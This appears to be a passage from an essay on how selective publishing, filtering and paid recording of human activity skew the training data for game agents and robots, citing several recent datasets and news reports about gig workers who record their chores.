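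Physical Intelligence tested a similar conflict with its robots. In the training data, clearing a table meant putting rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. When the researchers asked for the reverse, the company's π0.7 model complied much more often than its earlier models. It also moved food from a microwave to a fridge after learning only the opposite, but it needed generated pictures of each next step. Clear instructions can therefore override a pattern in the data. But "behave normally" is much less specific than "put the dishes in the bin", and the researchers didn't test anything like it.

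The label "ordinary" is least reliable when ordinary behaviour is rare. Suppose one recording in 200 shows an ordinary session, and a labelling program recognises 95% of these but also marks 1% of the other recordings as ordinary. About two-thirds of the recordings labelled "ordinary" would be something else. Even a model that learned the label perfectly would give the user the wrong kind of behaviour most of the time.

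### Paying for ordinary recordings

When developers commission recordings, the people in them don't decide whether to publish them. ByteDance collected part of its agent's training data by having annotators play games while software recorded the screen, keys, mouse and microphone. The annotators had to explain their thinking aloud at least three times a minute. These recordings provided 127 billion of the roughly 500 billion tokens, or units of data, in the first stage of training, which included more than 20,000 hours of play in total. The finished agent succeeded about twice as often as the previous best on a set of Minecraft tasks. Because the agent also trained on other data, this result doesn't show what the commissioned play contributed.

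Telling people to talk changed how they played. Some stopped to speak, so many of their thoughts were recorded alongside no action. In a later stage, the researchers had the model write its own candidate thoughts and kept only those that led it to predict the player's real action. They had also chosen games that call for reasoning, so the sample wasn't typical of what people play.

Robotics companies commission far more footage, mostly from cameras that people wear while they work. Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues (2026) released 10,124 hours of footage by 12,227 paid contributors in *HubEgo-100K*. Each contributor recorded a named task, such as sewing or engine repair, in their own workplace or home, without a script. Other collections are larger. Egocentric-100K contains 100,405 hours of manual labour, and *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) reports that a model called Dyna-2 used a million hours of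 human video.

This footage teaches robots useful skills. Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, trained a model on 20,854 hours of first-person video from homes, factories, shops and schools. After further training that included robot data, its average success rate on difficult hand tasks was 54% higher than without the video. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) varied the amount of first-person video while keeping the robot data and the number of training steps fixed. Success on four tasks rose with each increase in video, from none to 7,831 hours. Both studies compare more footage with less, so they don't show whether ordinary footage gives robots better goals or habits than selected footage would.

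Filtering may remove much of what makes work ordinary before the footage reaches a robot. Amirian and colleagues keep only segments in which a person's hands are doing the named task, and they cut long stretches without hands in view, so a bricklayer stepping back for a minute to see whether the wall is straight could be cut. They also remove documents and screens to protect privacy, which could remove the moment when someone reads the manual. Episodes that mainly show measuring or inspecting make up 137 hours, or 1.4% of the total, though this doesn't count quick checks within other tasks.

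These cuts have a practical purpose. Amirian and colleagues cite a study in which training with raw first-person video made a robot perform worse than training on robot data alone. Keeping only clips with a steady camera and visible hands made it perform better, though the differences were only one or two percentage points. The cuts probably help a robot learn how to lay a brick, but they remove evidence about when to stop and look at the wall.

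Developers then choose again from what remains. Amirian and colleagues rebalanced the hours so that no task dominated, and they warn that the result doesn't reflect how often people do each task. *Zeva-Ego* (2026) describes a model trained on 4,439 hours, sampled by type of task, from a 10,000-hour collection of factory footage. Shao's *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (2026) reports that the start-up Memories.ai says its network recorded more than a million hours in one month. The company describes the footage in text so that customers can search for particular actions. An Nvidia executive told Shao that developers need to find the right "corner-case examples". A customer who bought only those would recreate the skew of a highlight collection, even though the footage came from ordinary work.

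### How pay and cameras change behaviour

Being paid gives people new reasons for what they do. Kim (2026), in *The Gig Workers who are Training Humanoid Robots at Home*, describes a medical student in Nigeria who makes his bed slowly and carefully so that his hands stay in the frame. A learner might conclude that people like making beds slowly. According to the television station KEYT, another company, Micro1, gives recorders filming instructions and a list of chores, and requires them to submit at least 10 hours a week. A recorder who is short of hours might well wipe a table that is already clean to meet the requirement.

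Some paid recordings probably show work that would have happened anyway. In PetaPixel's *People Are Wearing Cameras While Cleaning to Teach AI* (2026), a man who earns $80 for two hours of footage says, "I need to do chores anyway." But according to the article, companies also reject some footage, so recorders learn what to avoid.

Selection by acceptance should be much milder than selection by publication. Suppose a company accepts 95% of recordings in which people work slowly with their hands in view, and 50% of the rest. With β set to 1 in the earlier reward formula, this adds ln 1.9, or about 0.6 units, to the apparent reward for working this way, whereas selective publishing added 4.6 units for fast runs. The calculation leaves out the effect of people changing how they work to get their recordings accepted, which could be larger.

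People who don't know why a camera is there can't adapt their work to suit a robot. In NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026), a textile worker in India has been told three times to wear a camera, and learns its purpose only from the reporter. Her recordings may be more natural, but she made them without giving informed consent. She might also work differently because she thinks her manager will watch.

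Failures recorded on request may also be unnatural. In *IndEgo* (2025), a collection of industrial recordings, participants repeated some sequences with mistakes so that researchers could test whether a model detected them. Adding failures helped robot reward models, but a deliberate mistake may look different from one the person is trying to avoid. It also probably lacks the moment when the person realises what has happened.

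A company could avoid some of these problems by setting aside a random sample of its recordings and cutting only what privacy requires. The sample could be small. In the speedrun example, if players wanted completion, ten randomly chosen runs would have an 82% chance of including no fast ones. That result would favour completion by about 7,800 to 1, almost as strongly as the ten uploaded videos did for the learner that knew s exactly. With one fast run among the ten, the odds would still be about 100 to 1.
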